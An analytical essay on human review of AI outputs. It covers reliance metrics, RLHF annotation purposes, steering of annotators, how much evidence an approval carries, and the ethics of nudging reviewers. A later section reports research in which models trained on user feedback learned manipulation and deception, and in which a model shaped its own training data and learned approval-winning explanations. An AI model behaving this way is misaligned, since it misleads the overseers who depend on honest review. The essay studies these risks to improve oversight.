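Researchers who study how people use AI advice have developed their own measures but haven't agreed on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance.

About half of the experiments used a newer pair of measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the final answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI (*Biased Minds Meet Biased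 AI*, 2025).

These measures fit easily into signal detection theory. If we count accepting right advice as the success and accepting wrong advice as the mistake, then for yes-or-no questions

d′ = *z*(relative AI reliance) + *z*(relative self-reliance).

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) covers ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.43. People mostly stuck to their first answer and were poor at recognising when to change it. Berger and colleagues show that accepting more advice can raise accuracy when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if discrimination stays poor, but can lower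 it when the person is more accurate.

If one of the two measures rises and the other falls, the threshold has probably moved. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people were more likely to adopt correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only described features of the case. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, which suggests the threshold moved the other way.

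A cue that improves judgement should make reviewers accept more right outputs, reject more wrong ones, or both, without making either measure worse. In the meal-planning experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who saw the AI's confidence or answered questions from the AI became more likely to follow right suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. This is the pattern designers want, but the groups were small.

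Some researchers combine the two rates into a single number. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists sums and ratios among the measures in use. A ratio of acceptance rates, like the one Bo and colleagues used, can change greatly when only the reviewer's threshold changes. Someone with a d′ of 1 might accept 93% of right advice and 69% of wrong advice, a ratio of 1.3. If the same person became much stricter but no better at telling right advice from wrong, they might accept 31% and 7%, a ratio of 4.6.

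*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each kind of failure lowers participants' scores. It calculates two benchmarks. The first is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the person's own answer and the AI's in each case. The second is the best score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, but in the cases where it helps most. The gap between the two benchmarks is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the second benchmark and the participants' actual score is the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

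Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the best possible score came from following the AI in the wrong cases, so a cue that only made them more sceptical would have helped almost not at all. The best possible score assumes perfect knowledge of the experiment's own data, which exaggerates how much people could have gained, but a more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

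Most of these measures require people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. Reviewers who see the AI's output first never record an answer of their own, so a team can't calculate relative reliance for them. It can still calculate d′ and *c* from planted outputs.

### What researchers need to report

Readers can judge whether a cue improves discrimination if the researchers report:

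- how many right and wrong outputs reviewers saw with and without the cue, and how many of each they rejected
- how they established which outputs were right, and whether planted errors resembled the AI's real ones
- for a case-specific cue, separate results for the cases where the cue was right and where it was wrong
- d′ and *c* with margins of error that allow for differences between reviewers
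- how long reviewers spent and what they opened, which may show whether they checked more or only rejected more
- the share of outputs that were wrong in the experiment, and the share at which the cue would break even for a stated ratio of costs

Asking reviewers how sure they are would also help. If they choose between "surely wrong", "probably wrong", "probably right" and "surely right", researchers can calculate *H* and *F* three times, by counting only the first answer as a rejection, then the first two, then the first three. The three pairs of rates show whether the two curves are equally wide, which a single pair can't. If Duolingo's proctors had rated their certainty in both tests, Belzak and colleagues could have checked whether the results before and after the revision lay on the same curve.

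## What is a reviewer's verdict for, and when does steering spoil it?

Measures such as d′ show whether a cue helps reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones. Whether the cue does harm also depends on what the verdict is for. Suppose a screen nudges reviewers towards the answer that a company's own staff would give. The nudge improves their work if the company hired them to apply its style guide, but it spoils the results if the company wants to learn what the public considers offensive, because the verdicts shift towards the staff's views.

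### Coyne's three models

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) separates these purposes for people whose judgements help train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare or rate a model's outputs. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would score any output. They then adjust the first model so that its outputs score well.

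On the extension model, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They tended to turn down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

On the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something they don't know, which may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or what a community thinks. On the authority model, the annotators' verdicts bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not they are likely to be right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature", which might decide whether a chatbot should take sides on a disputed political question.

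Coyne works out what each model implies for selecting annotators, instructing them, and checking and combining their answers. The implications for nudges follow fairly directly:

| Purpose of the verdict | Example | Harmless or helpful cue | Cue that spoils the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | Does this reply fit our house style? | Pushes towards the designers' answer | Pushes towards the AI's answer where the designers would disagree |
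| Evidence about a fact | Is this dosage correct? | Helps people tell right from wrong | Makes people accept right and wrong outputs alike |
| Evidence about a community's views | Would people here find this offensive? | Makes the question clearer | Moves answers away from what people think |
| Authority | Should the system take a side? | Gives people facts they can use | Pushes towards any particular answer |

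A pre-filled AI label suits the extension model only if the AI already reproduces the designers' judgement, in which case the designers hardly need the annotator. On the authority model, even a nudge towards a sensible answer is a problem, because the annotators were supposed to choose the answer. Coyne argues that the two models can't be combined. If designers train annotators to agree with them and overrule those who don't, they remove the independence that gave the verdicts their authority, and a strong default could do the same.

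Evidence and authority are more compatible purposes. Coyne borrows the example of a jury. People have reason to accept its verdict both because it tends to be right and because the jurors were chosen at random. A cue that helps jurors understand the trial evidence serves both purposes, but one that steers their vote undermines the verdict's authority, even if the verdict is right.

### From training data to live approvals

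Coyne wrote about training data, where developers often combine several judgements. Most of the scheme also applies to live approvals, although an approval may take effect at once, with nobody else to correct a mistake. Duolingo's exam proctors supply evidence about what a test taker did, and they extend the company's judgement about what counts as cheating. When Duolingo removed irregular typing from its list of suspicious behaviour, it was correcting how proctors applied its rule, but it still needed them to look at the video for themselves.

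Authority needs the most adjustment. Coyne's annotators could gain it only as a representative group whose verdicts the designers had agreed to accept. A programmer using Claude Code has it because the files are theirs. When the agent asks to delete a folder, the programmer has to judge whether the command will do what the agent described and whether they want the folder gone. Somebody else could check the first but not the second. Listing the files that would be deleted helps the programmer make both judgements, but preselecting "Yes" does not.

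Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. The same approach could work in oversight tools, which could use AI to help reviewers check what a command does but set no default for whether to run it.

Live approval also serves to make a particular person answerable for the result, a purpose that training labels mostly lack. Coyne warns that a company can call its annotators independent while controlling their answers, so that responsibility seems to pass to them when most of it stays with the company. A firm would be doing much the same if it designed a screen on which people approve nearly everything and then advertised the outputs as "human-approved".

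### Steering people to fit a formula

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) deliberately steered annotators in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A preference model is a formula for how likely someone is to choose one option over another, given how much they value the outcomes. RLHF needs one because the algorithm is given only people's choices and has to infer their values from them.

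In the main experiments, participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then chose between pairs of short paths. One preference model assumes that people compare the points each path has earned so far. Another assumes that they compare regret, or how far each path falls short of the best possible play. Both models turn the difference between the paths, *x*, into a probability:

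probability of choosing the better path = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Suppose path A picks up two coins in three moves but heads away from the destination, while path B heads straight for it and picks up none. A scores −1 and B scores −3, but the best possible final score is 41 after A and 45 after B. The first model gives A an 88% chance of being chosen, because A is two points ahead. The second gives B a 98% chance, because the best possible final score is four points higher after B.

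If a person chooses B for its better finish, an algorithm that uses the first model will wrongly infer that coins are bad, because within those three moves B differs from A only in having no coins. Developers could avoid this by finding a model that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to make people's choices fit the model.

They displayed each path's points or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one or the other, or changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows the share of choices that matched the intended rule with and without each intervention.

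| Intervention | Rule: points so far | Rule: least regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figures | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Teaching the rule | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Teaching the rule, then testing it in a different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

Rewording the question is the closest of these to a pure nudge, but it had a clear effect only for the "points so far" rule. In a version of the game with random jumps, it didn't reliably move people towards either intended rule, and one wording shifted their choices towards a rule it wasn't meant to promote.

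The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, but the others had only nine or ten per group. The significance tests also treat each person's many choices as independent. In the main experiment on wording, the researchers removed 33 of 60 participants for failing checks of understanding or attention, so the results describe people who had learned the game well.

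Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues defend their steering by saying they tried to change only how people turn their values into choices, not the values themselves. Everyone had learned the same points system, so the underlying reward stayed fixed, and the researchers could compare what the algorithm learned with the game's real points. In most comparisons, learning from steered choices led to near-optimal play more often than learning from ordinary ones. The main exception was teaching people to count the points scored so far, which gave worse results. The researchers attribute this partly to missing examples in the data.

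The obvious objection is that data made to fit an assumption can't test it. A 76% match after training shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that people naturally choose this way. For the group that learned to count points, the question became "which path has the highest score so far?", which is closer to arithmetic than to a preference. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 to 7, these participants averaged 4.2, while those who learned the regret rule averaged 6.3, so some people were evidently applying a rule they didn't fully agree with.

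The defence answers part of this objection. Asking people to report a temperature in Celsius doesn't change the weather, and makes their reports easier to use. Similarly, if a person already has settled values, an agreed way of expressing them may help the algorithm. The researchers can look at their control groups to see how people choose unprompted. They also suggest collecting choices under different rules, since each rule may reveal something another misses. For example, choices based on points so far can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while choices based on regret can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

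Outside a game, however, there may be no settled value to hold fixed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that one annotator had rated the same reply to the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests differed only in wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in about one case in six. That figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many simpler comparisons probably do reflect stable preferences. But when people form a view only once they are asked, how they are asked may affect the view they form.

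Factual review mostly avoids this problem, because whether a command is dangerous doesn't depend on how anyone phrases the question. But a reviewer's verdict is informative only if it depends on whether the command is dangerous. When it depends on something else, such as an interface cue, we can calculate how much evidence is lost.

### What one approval is worth

Suppose 90% of an AI's outputs are right, which means odds of 9 to 1. An approval changes those odds as follows:

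odds after approval = odds before × (share of right outputs approved ÷ share of wrong outputs approved)

A reviewer who approves 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by 3. That gives 27 to 1, or a probability of about 0.96. If a cue steers the reviewer into approving 98% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, the multiplier falls to 1.4. The odds are then 12.6 to 1, or about 0.93. For 1,000 outputs, the figures are:

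| | Unsteered reviewer | Steered reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved, of 900 | 810 | 882 |
| Wrong outputs approved, of 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Chance that an approved output is right | 96.4% | 92.6% |
| Chance that a rejected output is wrong | 44% | 63% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 88.0% | 91.2% |

The steered reviewer is more accurate overall, but their approval is weaker evidence that an output is acceptable. They reject far fewer outputs, though each rejection is stronger evidence of a problem, because someone who approves almost everything probably has a good reason for refusing. If people rely on review mainly to make approved outputs safe, the cue has made review worse.

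Most of the loss comes from leniency. A reviewer who became equally lenient, but no worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, would approve 98% of right outputs and about 60% of wrong ones. An approval would then raise the probability that an output is right to about 0.94. A cue that made the same reviewer stricter would make approvals more informative and rejections less so.

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every safe one, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only 1.16. If 90% of the commands in a queue were safe, about 91% of the approved ones would be safe.

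Steering can also make a verdict more informative. If all of Duolingo's genuine alerts were correct, an alert that proctors upheld was stronger evidence of cheating under the revised guidelines, with a multiplier of 3.0 compared with 1.8 under the original ones.

If a reviewer approves an output only because of its confidence score, the approval adds no evidence beyond the score, but someone who sees both may take it as further support. This can happen even when the score is reliable.

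### Three approvals from one cue

Organisations often ask several people to review important outputs. If three unsteered reviewers whose errors are unrelated all approve an output, each approval triples the odds, raising them from 9:1 to 243:1, or a probability of 99.6%.

Now suppose all three reviewers see the same cue, which persuades them all to approve the same 80% of right outputs and 57% of wrong ones. They judge the rest independently, as before. Each reviewer then approves 98% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones overall, the same rates as the steered reviewer in the table.

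| | Share of outputs that all approve | Chance that an approved output is right |
|---|---|---|
| One unsteered reviewer | 84% | 96.4% |
| Three unsteered reviewers | 66% | 99.6% |
| One steered reviewer | 95% | 92.6% |
| Three reviewers steered by the same cue | 91% | 93.6% |

The second and third steered reviewers together add only one percentage point to the probability that the output is correct. A manager who saw three approvals and assumed the reviewers had worked independently would expect about one error in 240 approved outputs, but the real figure would be about one in 16. The manager might also find the agreement reassuring. If a fourth reviewer who hadn't seen the cue approved the output, the probability would rise to about 98%, a much bigger gain than the second and third approvals provided together.

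Real reviewers are never fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that when three people judged the emotion in a short video clip, all three were wrong 2.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Among forecasters, it found that sharing training produced no extra shared errors, but two members of the same team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams. This suggests that seeing the same answer threatens independence more than learning the same method, though the teams may not have been random, so other similarities between teammates could explain the result.

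An experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), also suggests that AI help need not make people's later errors more alike. One group diagnosed 15 cases with AI help and then 15 more without it. On the later cases, the group's combined diagnoses were 93.2% accurate, 2.6 points below what independent errors would have given. The gap was 5.3 points for people who had never had the AI. The assisted group seems to have learned from the AI without all picking up the same mistakes. But another group, given a different kind of help during training, had a slightly larger gap than the people without AI.

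### When the model supplies the cue

A cue can come from the same model that produced the output, for example as a confidence score or a short explanation of why the answer is correct. If the model misread a source when it wrote a claim, it may make the same mistake when it rates the claim. A reviewer who relies on the rating will tend to miss the errors that the model can't detect, which are the ones that most need human review.

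Suppose a separate checking system puts a green tick on 95% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. By the same formula, a tick raises the probability that an output is right from 90% to about 96%. If the model instead ticks its own outputs, and marks 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones, a tick raises that probability only to 90.5%. The two ticks would look identical on the screen, but a reviewer who trusted them equally would approve far more errors with the second.

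Using a different company's model for the cue may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models choose the better of two responses and measured how far their errors coincided. They calculated how many independent judges a group is worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between errors)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The strong models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of weaker models (0.07). A weaker checker may therefore catch things that a strong one misses, although it will also make more mistakes.

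Agreement between models can be misleading for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous mistakes would have been almost nonexistent. Showing human reviewers "nine out of nine models agree" would be a very persuasive cue, and they would most need to resist it when all nine models were wrong.

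### Approvals that become training data

Developers may also use reviewers' approvals to train the next version of the model. If they treat approved outputs as good examples, steering raises the share of errors among those examples from 3.6% to 7.4% in the example of 1,000 outputs. When the cue comes from the model, those errors will tend to be ones the model was already confident about. The developers may not notice, because labels from assisted reviewers also inflate the model's test scores.

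*Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows how a model can influence its own training data even without a cue on the screen. Annotators usually record which response they prefer but not why. If biased responses are also better written, people choose them for the writing, and training strengthens the bias along with the style. In the experiments, training made models more biased, even when the researchers used an outside reward model without the bias. A persuasive confidence line could have a similar effect, since the training data would include the approval but not the line that prompted it.

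Training on approvals could also change the cue. If a model writes an explanation beside each output and developers reward the model whenever a person approves, it will tend to learn explanations that win approval, whether or not they help people find mistakes. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports that training models to get positive feedback from users reliably led to manipulation and deception. That research didn't involve professional reviewers, who might be harder to mislead. But a reviewer whose approvals depend heavily on the explanation gives the model the same incentive, and each round of training would make the explanation more persuasive without necessarily improving the output.

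## Is it acceptable to nudge the person who is meant to be in control?

People who review AI outputs are there to exercise control, and a nudge gives part of that control to whoever designed the screen. This may be objectionable even if it makes their judgements more accurate. Two example screens make the arguments easier to judge. The first has "Approve" already selected when each output appears. The second displays a request beside the output to open the source before deciding, which the reviewer can ignore.

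### If no screen is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein call opposition to nudging a "literal non-starter", because people always choose in some context and the context always influences them. As Hansen and Jespersen (2013) describe in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, Thaler and Sunstein also argue that people who dislike a nudge can still choose otherwise. They add that a government should nudge people only towards what those people would judge good for themselves, by methods it could defend in public.

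The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) accept that context influences choices whether or not anyone intends it. But they argue that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", in a passage Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*. Hansen and Jespersen make a similar point by parody when they say that everyone must die eventually, but that doesn't justify killing anyone. It is bad luck if a reviewer misses an error because of where a button happened to be, but if a manager put the button there to raise the approval rate, the reviewer has unknowingly carried out part of the manager's plan.

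Designers of review screens can't avoid influencing individual verdicts, but they can usually avoid pushing them all the same way, so the lack of a neutral design is also a weaker argument for nudging than it seems. The form can start with neither answer selected, and the software can randomise which button comes first, so that each verdict gets any advantage of coming first half the time. Randomising has a practical drawback, because reviewers might click the wrong button out of habit, but a designer who keeps the order fixed can still avoid preselecting "Approve".

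Hausman and Welch's reply is awkward for designers, though, because keeping an accidental layout becomes a decision once a team learns, from tests with planted errors, that the layout makes reviewers miss more of them. Hansen and Jespersen describe public officials in a similar position: once they know that a detail of the context matters, they can neglect the people it affects or influence them on purpose.

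Thaler and Sunstein also question the usual reason for leaving people alone, which is that they choose well, or at least better than others would choose for them. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed that reviewers often don't choose well. This is a good reason to help reviewers, but it doesn't mean the designer would judge better, since the designer has usually never seen the output.

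### Can the reviewer see what the nudge is doing?

For Hansen and Jespersen, a nudge is transparent if we can reasonably expect people who encounter it to recognise both its aim and its method. They also separate nudges that work through conscious thought from those that work automatically, which gives four types:

| | Transparent | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Works through conscious thought | "Look right" painted on London streets | Describing the risks of a treatment so that patients choose it |
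| Works automatically | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria, so that people eat less |

Like the writing on the street, the prompt to open the source has a purpose that reviewers can see, and they can ignore it. On Hansen and Jespersen's account, reviewers therefore remain responsible for their decisions, and the designer is responsible only for the mild interruption.

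The preselected button is harder to classify as transparent or hidden. Hansen and Jespersen classify a double-sided printing default as transparent, because people notice it when the pages come out. They classify a default that registers people as organ donors as hidden. Reviewers can see that "Approve" is selected, but they usually can't see why. The AI may be confident about this output, the form may preselect "Approve" for every output, or someone may have wanted the queue to move faster. Reviewers may also never learn that an output they approved was wrong, so the button seems closer to the organ-donor default.

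Hansen and Jespersen hold designers responsible for the effects and side effects of hidden nudges that work automatically, and require them to actively disclose these nudges. For example, if an employer redesigns the staff cafeteria so that people eat less, it should tell the staff what has changed and why. The staff can then object, and watch for side effects such as extra snacking.

Transparent nudges can have side effects too. In Philadelphia, planners painted imitation speed bumps on a half-mile stretch of road, and a month later the average speed had fallen from 38 to 23 miles per hour. Regular drivers might learn to ignore the painted bumps and then real ones as well, and Hansen and Jespersen would hold the planners responsible for that. Similarly, if a prompt keeps sending reviewers to sources that contain nothing new to them, they may start to ignore the prompt even when the source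 matters.

According to Grundmann's *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, Sunstein has proposed a different test, under which a nudge is manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for rational choice. By this test, the preselected button is suspect even if a label explains it, because saving the reviewer a click doesn't appeal to reason, though the label may.

### Does a preselected answer give a reason?

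The philosopher Neil Levy denies that nudges bypass people's reasoning. In Grundmann's summary, Levy argues that people treat a default as an implicit recommendation, and that following a trustworthy recommendation is rational even if people do it without conscious thought. Grundmann replies that people often keep a default because changing it takes effort, whether or not it provides useful evidence.

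In *Nudging for Judging that p*, Piedrahita and Vermaire suggest settling such disputes by asking whether the reason a nudge gives people is strong enough to explain its effect, since almost any nudge gives some reason to believe something. They reserve the word "nudge" for influences that have more effect than the reasons they provide can explain and that leave people able to revise the belief. Opt-out rules for organ donation, for example, have raised registration more than official appeals have, which would not be expected if defaults were only recommendations.

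A review team could make the same comparison. Suppose reviewers approve 80% of outputs on a plain form, 86% when the screen shows "AI recommends approval", and 93% when "Approve" is also preselected. The first six-point increase could be a reasonable response to evidence, but the next seven points could not if preselection adds no information beyond the recommendation reviewers have already seen. The effect of preselection might also be very small, as Green and Chen's experiment with pre-filled estimates suggests.

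Preselecting "Approve" for every output is harder to defend as a recommendation, because it gives reviewers no reason to approve one output rather than another. At most it suggests that outputs are usually fine, which the designer could say more clearly with a number. Levy's account allows for harmful nudges. In a passage that Piedrahita and Vermaire quote, he writes that badly designed environments undermine autonomy "by feeding bad reasons to us".

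The prompt to open the source gives no reason for either verdict. It is more like what Levy calls a nudge to reason, which makes people more responsive to evidence. He gives the example in *Nudges in a post truth world* (BMJ, 2017) of choosing a messenger who shares the audience's politics, because people tend to dismiss factual claims from the other side. Keeling replies in *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics* that Levy hasn't shown that such nudges respect autonomy. That worry is reasonable in the messenger case, because a well-chosen messenger can also make a false claim more persuasive. It is less pressing for the prompt, because a reviewer who opens the source may find that it contradicts the output.

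Piedrahita and Vermaire call a nudge "enabling" if it helps people respond to reasons they already have, for instance by removing something that would have misled them. Clearing a preselected answer from a form would be one example, and a prompt to look at evidence already on the screen could be another. They find enabling nudges easier to justify than other nudges, but warn that enabling nudges can still be patronising or deprive people of chances to develop their own skills.

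### A nudger who knows the answer

Grundmann asks whether people can know something if they believe it only because of a nudge. He imagines a party leader convicted of murder on overwhelming evidence. Loyal party members refuse to believe he is guilty, so the court's public relations manager chooses unflattering pictures and presents the story in a way that makes him look suspicious. Most of the members then come to believe in his guilt.

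Grundmann concludes that a belief someone was nudged into may count as knowledge, typically provided that the person nudging them knows the facts, wants them to believe the truth, and nudges them systematically and effectively. His conclusion also depends on two disputed assumptions: that a belief counts as knowledge if the method behind it could not easily have led to a false one, and that this method includes the person doing the nudging.

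Suppose a system that is almost never wrong preselects "Approve" or "Reject" for each output. On Grundmann's assumptions, a reviewer who always kept the selected answer might know which outputs were right, but the review would add nothing. A nudger who already knows the right verdict doesn't need a reviewer, except perhaps as someone to hold responsible. If the designer doesn't know the right verdict, preselecting one doesn't meet Grundmann's first condition. The prompt to open the source doesn't have this problem, because its designer only needs to know that the source is worth reading.

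### Interfering for the reviewer's own good

In *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), Ahlstrom-Vij argues that we are sometimes justified in interfering with how other people form their beliefs. Most people overestimate their own reasoning, so they see why others should use reasoning aids but not why they should too. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues gives this some support, since participants didn't recognise which exercise worked best for them.

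Croce (2020), in *Epistemic Paternalism, Personal Sovereignty, and One's Own Good*, sets out the three conditions in Ahlstrom-Vij's definition. They apply differently to the two screens:

| Condition | Preselected "Approve" | Prompt to open the source |
|---|---|---|
| It interferes with people's freedom to inquire as they see fit | Slightly | Slightly |
| Nobody consults them about it | Usually | Usually |
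| Its purpose is to improve their knowledge or understanding | Rarely, as it mostly saves time | Yes |

The preselected button usually fails the last condition, so a defence of epistemic paternalism doesn't justify it. The prompt meets all three conditions unless the team consults its reviewers first, which would mean it is no longer paternalistic. An employer can consult thirty reviewers far more easily than a government can consult millions of citizens.

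Ahlstrom-Vij also requires that the practical reasons support the interference or are neutral. Many forced steps would fail this test because they take time. The alternative is to weigh the gain in accuracy against the lost time, but it may be unclear how to compare such different things. The philosopher Emma Bullock argues that Ahlstrom-Vij's test would rule out every interference, because overriding people's authority over their own inquiry is always a reason against interfering.

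Bullock's argument is mainly about people who would benefit from the interference themselves. Croce gives an example closer to AI review, in which two colleagues, Kate and Jerry, are shortlisting job applicants. Jerry has a bias against women that he doesn't recognise, so Kate gives him anonymous CVs to keep it from affecting his judgement. Croce asks whether Jerry is competent to make decisions about his own inquiry. But a simpler justification for what Kate does is that the applicants deserve a fair reading whatever Jerry would prefer.

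### Acting for others and taking the blame

A reviewer of AI outputs is in Jerry's position, since other people bear most of the consequences of a wrong verdict. This weakens the reviewer's claim to work without interference. Croce also discusses jurors who aren't allowed to hear certain evidence and clinicians who must use statistical prediction models. We may accept these restrictions for the sake of the defendant and the patient, even if the juror or clinician would rather decide alone.

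For the same reason, steering reviewers towards approval is harder to justify. A customer who keeps the default settings on a new phone to save time is mostly the one who suffers if they turn out to be wrong for him. If a preselected button makes a reviewer miss an error, the error may harm a debtor or a test taker who never saw the screen. Telling the reviewer about the button doesn't inform those people, so a company could apply Thaler and Sunstein's publicity test by asking whether it would be willing to tell everyone who relies on its reviews that "Approve" is preselected.

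Reviewers may also take the blame for errors that the interface helped cause. Suppose they approve 300 of 1,000 wrong outputs on a plain form, and 400 when "Approve" is preselected. A quarter of the missed errors are then due to the preselection, but nobody can tell which ones. Hansen and Jespersen note that nudges usually change how often people do something without determining any single choice. The log will show all 400 as approvals by named people who were free to reject the outputs.

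On Hansen and Jespersen's account, the designer is responsible for the effects of a nudge that works automatically, so a manager shouldn't blame all 400 errors on careless reviewers. But the reviewers are partly responsible too, because checking is their job and three-quarters of the errors would have got through anyway.

The designer may also profit from approvals. A company that sells an AI system can advertise a high approval rate, and one that charges for each completed task earns more if reviewers work quickly. Thaler and Sunstein's defence depends on the designer wanting what the chooser wants, and Grundmann requires that the nudger want people to believe the truth. If the company that sells the AI also designs the review screen, reviewers have less reason to assume that either condition holds. The company may still want errors caught, since they damage its reputation, but when the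 evidence is unclear it has a motive to prefer the layout that produces more approvals.

### Does nudging towards scrutiny escape these objections?

Reviewers have accepted a job checking outputs, so a prompt to check serves an aim they already have or ought to have. It can also offset pressures to accept outputs, such as a long queue or the extra typing a correction requires. And the designer can use it without knowing which outputs are wrong.

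A prompt to help reviewers catch factual errors is also easier to test than most nudges. Hausman (2022) points out in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that correcting flawed choices requires a standard of correctness. Thaler and Sunstein use people's own "purified" preferences as that standard, but behavioural research suggests that people don't have a stable ranking of the options. Factual review usually has a better standard. A team can plant errors and test whether its prompt helps reviewers catch them.

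But a prompt to check a source also reflects the designer's opinions that it is the right source, that reviewers don't open it often enough, and that checking it is worth the extra time. An experienced reviewer may know better. If the prompt appears only beside some outputs, the designer has also chosen which ones look suspicious, and reviewers may assume that the rest are safe. *Science communication, paternalism, and spillovers* argues that justified epistemic paternalism requires an unusually strong epistemic position, which most would-be paternalists are unlikely to have. Many designers who have never done the reviewers' job probably lack it too.

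Neutral wording in the prompt can reduce this problem. "Watch the video before deciding" leaves an exam proctor free to uphold or dismiss an alert, whereas "Look again for signs of cheating" suggests what the proctor should find. Even the neutral version could make some proctors stricter or more lenient, so the team would have to measure its effect.

Prompts to check aren't neutral, as the objection shows, but they aren't equivalent to preselected approval either. A reviewer who follows a prompt sees evidence that may contradict the designer's expectations, while one who accepts the default gives the answer the designer selected.

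### What if reviewers know about the nudge?

Disclosure is a common proposal for protecting people's autonomy, and *The Transparency of Nudging* (Pajmon and Strle, 2024) evaluates how well it does so. *Transparency and nudging* distinguishes three worries about hidden nudges: they may manipulate people, make a government's policies less legitimate, and stop working once people know about them. The philosopher Luc Bovens expressed the last worry when he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark" (quoted in Hansen and Jespersen).

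Experiments on defaults have mostly not supported this. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form with a preselected answer that states what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, and let the second group revise their answers. The default still influenced people's choices.

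*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns and colleagues, 2018) reports a laboratory experiment that used a default amount to encourage people to contribute money towards reducing carbon emissions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, some what it was for, and some both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect.

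Neither experiment asked a question with a correct answer. People who learned about the default in the medical form and kept their answer may have been content with it. Reviewers who learn that "Approve" is preselected to save time have a better reason to resist it, because it may lead them to make mistakes, so they may react differently. A review team would have to test this with planted errors.

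If the results do carry over, designers could openly explain prompts that remind reviewers to check without making them useless. But disclosure would also offer reviewers little protection from a default that favours approval. If preselecting "Approve" makes reviewers miss 100 more errors in every 1,000, they would still miss those 100 after being told about the default. Disclosure still has some value, since reviewers who know about a default can complain about it, and an auditor can ask what it does.

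### Building skill instead

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, recommend boosts as an alternative to nudges that raises fewer problems about autonomy. A boost builds a person's competence instead of steering a particular decision. The person has to take part willingly, so a boost can't work in secret. Its effects should also last after the training or aid is removed.

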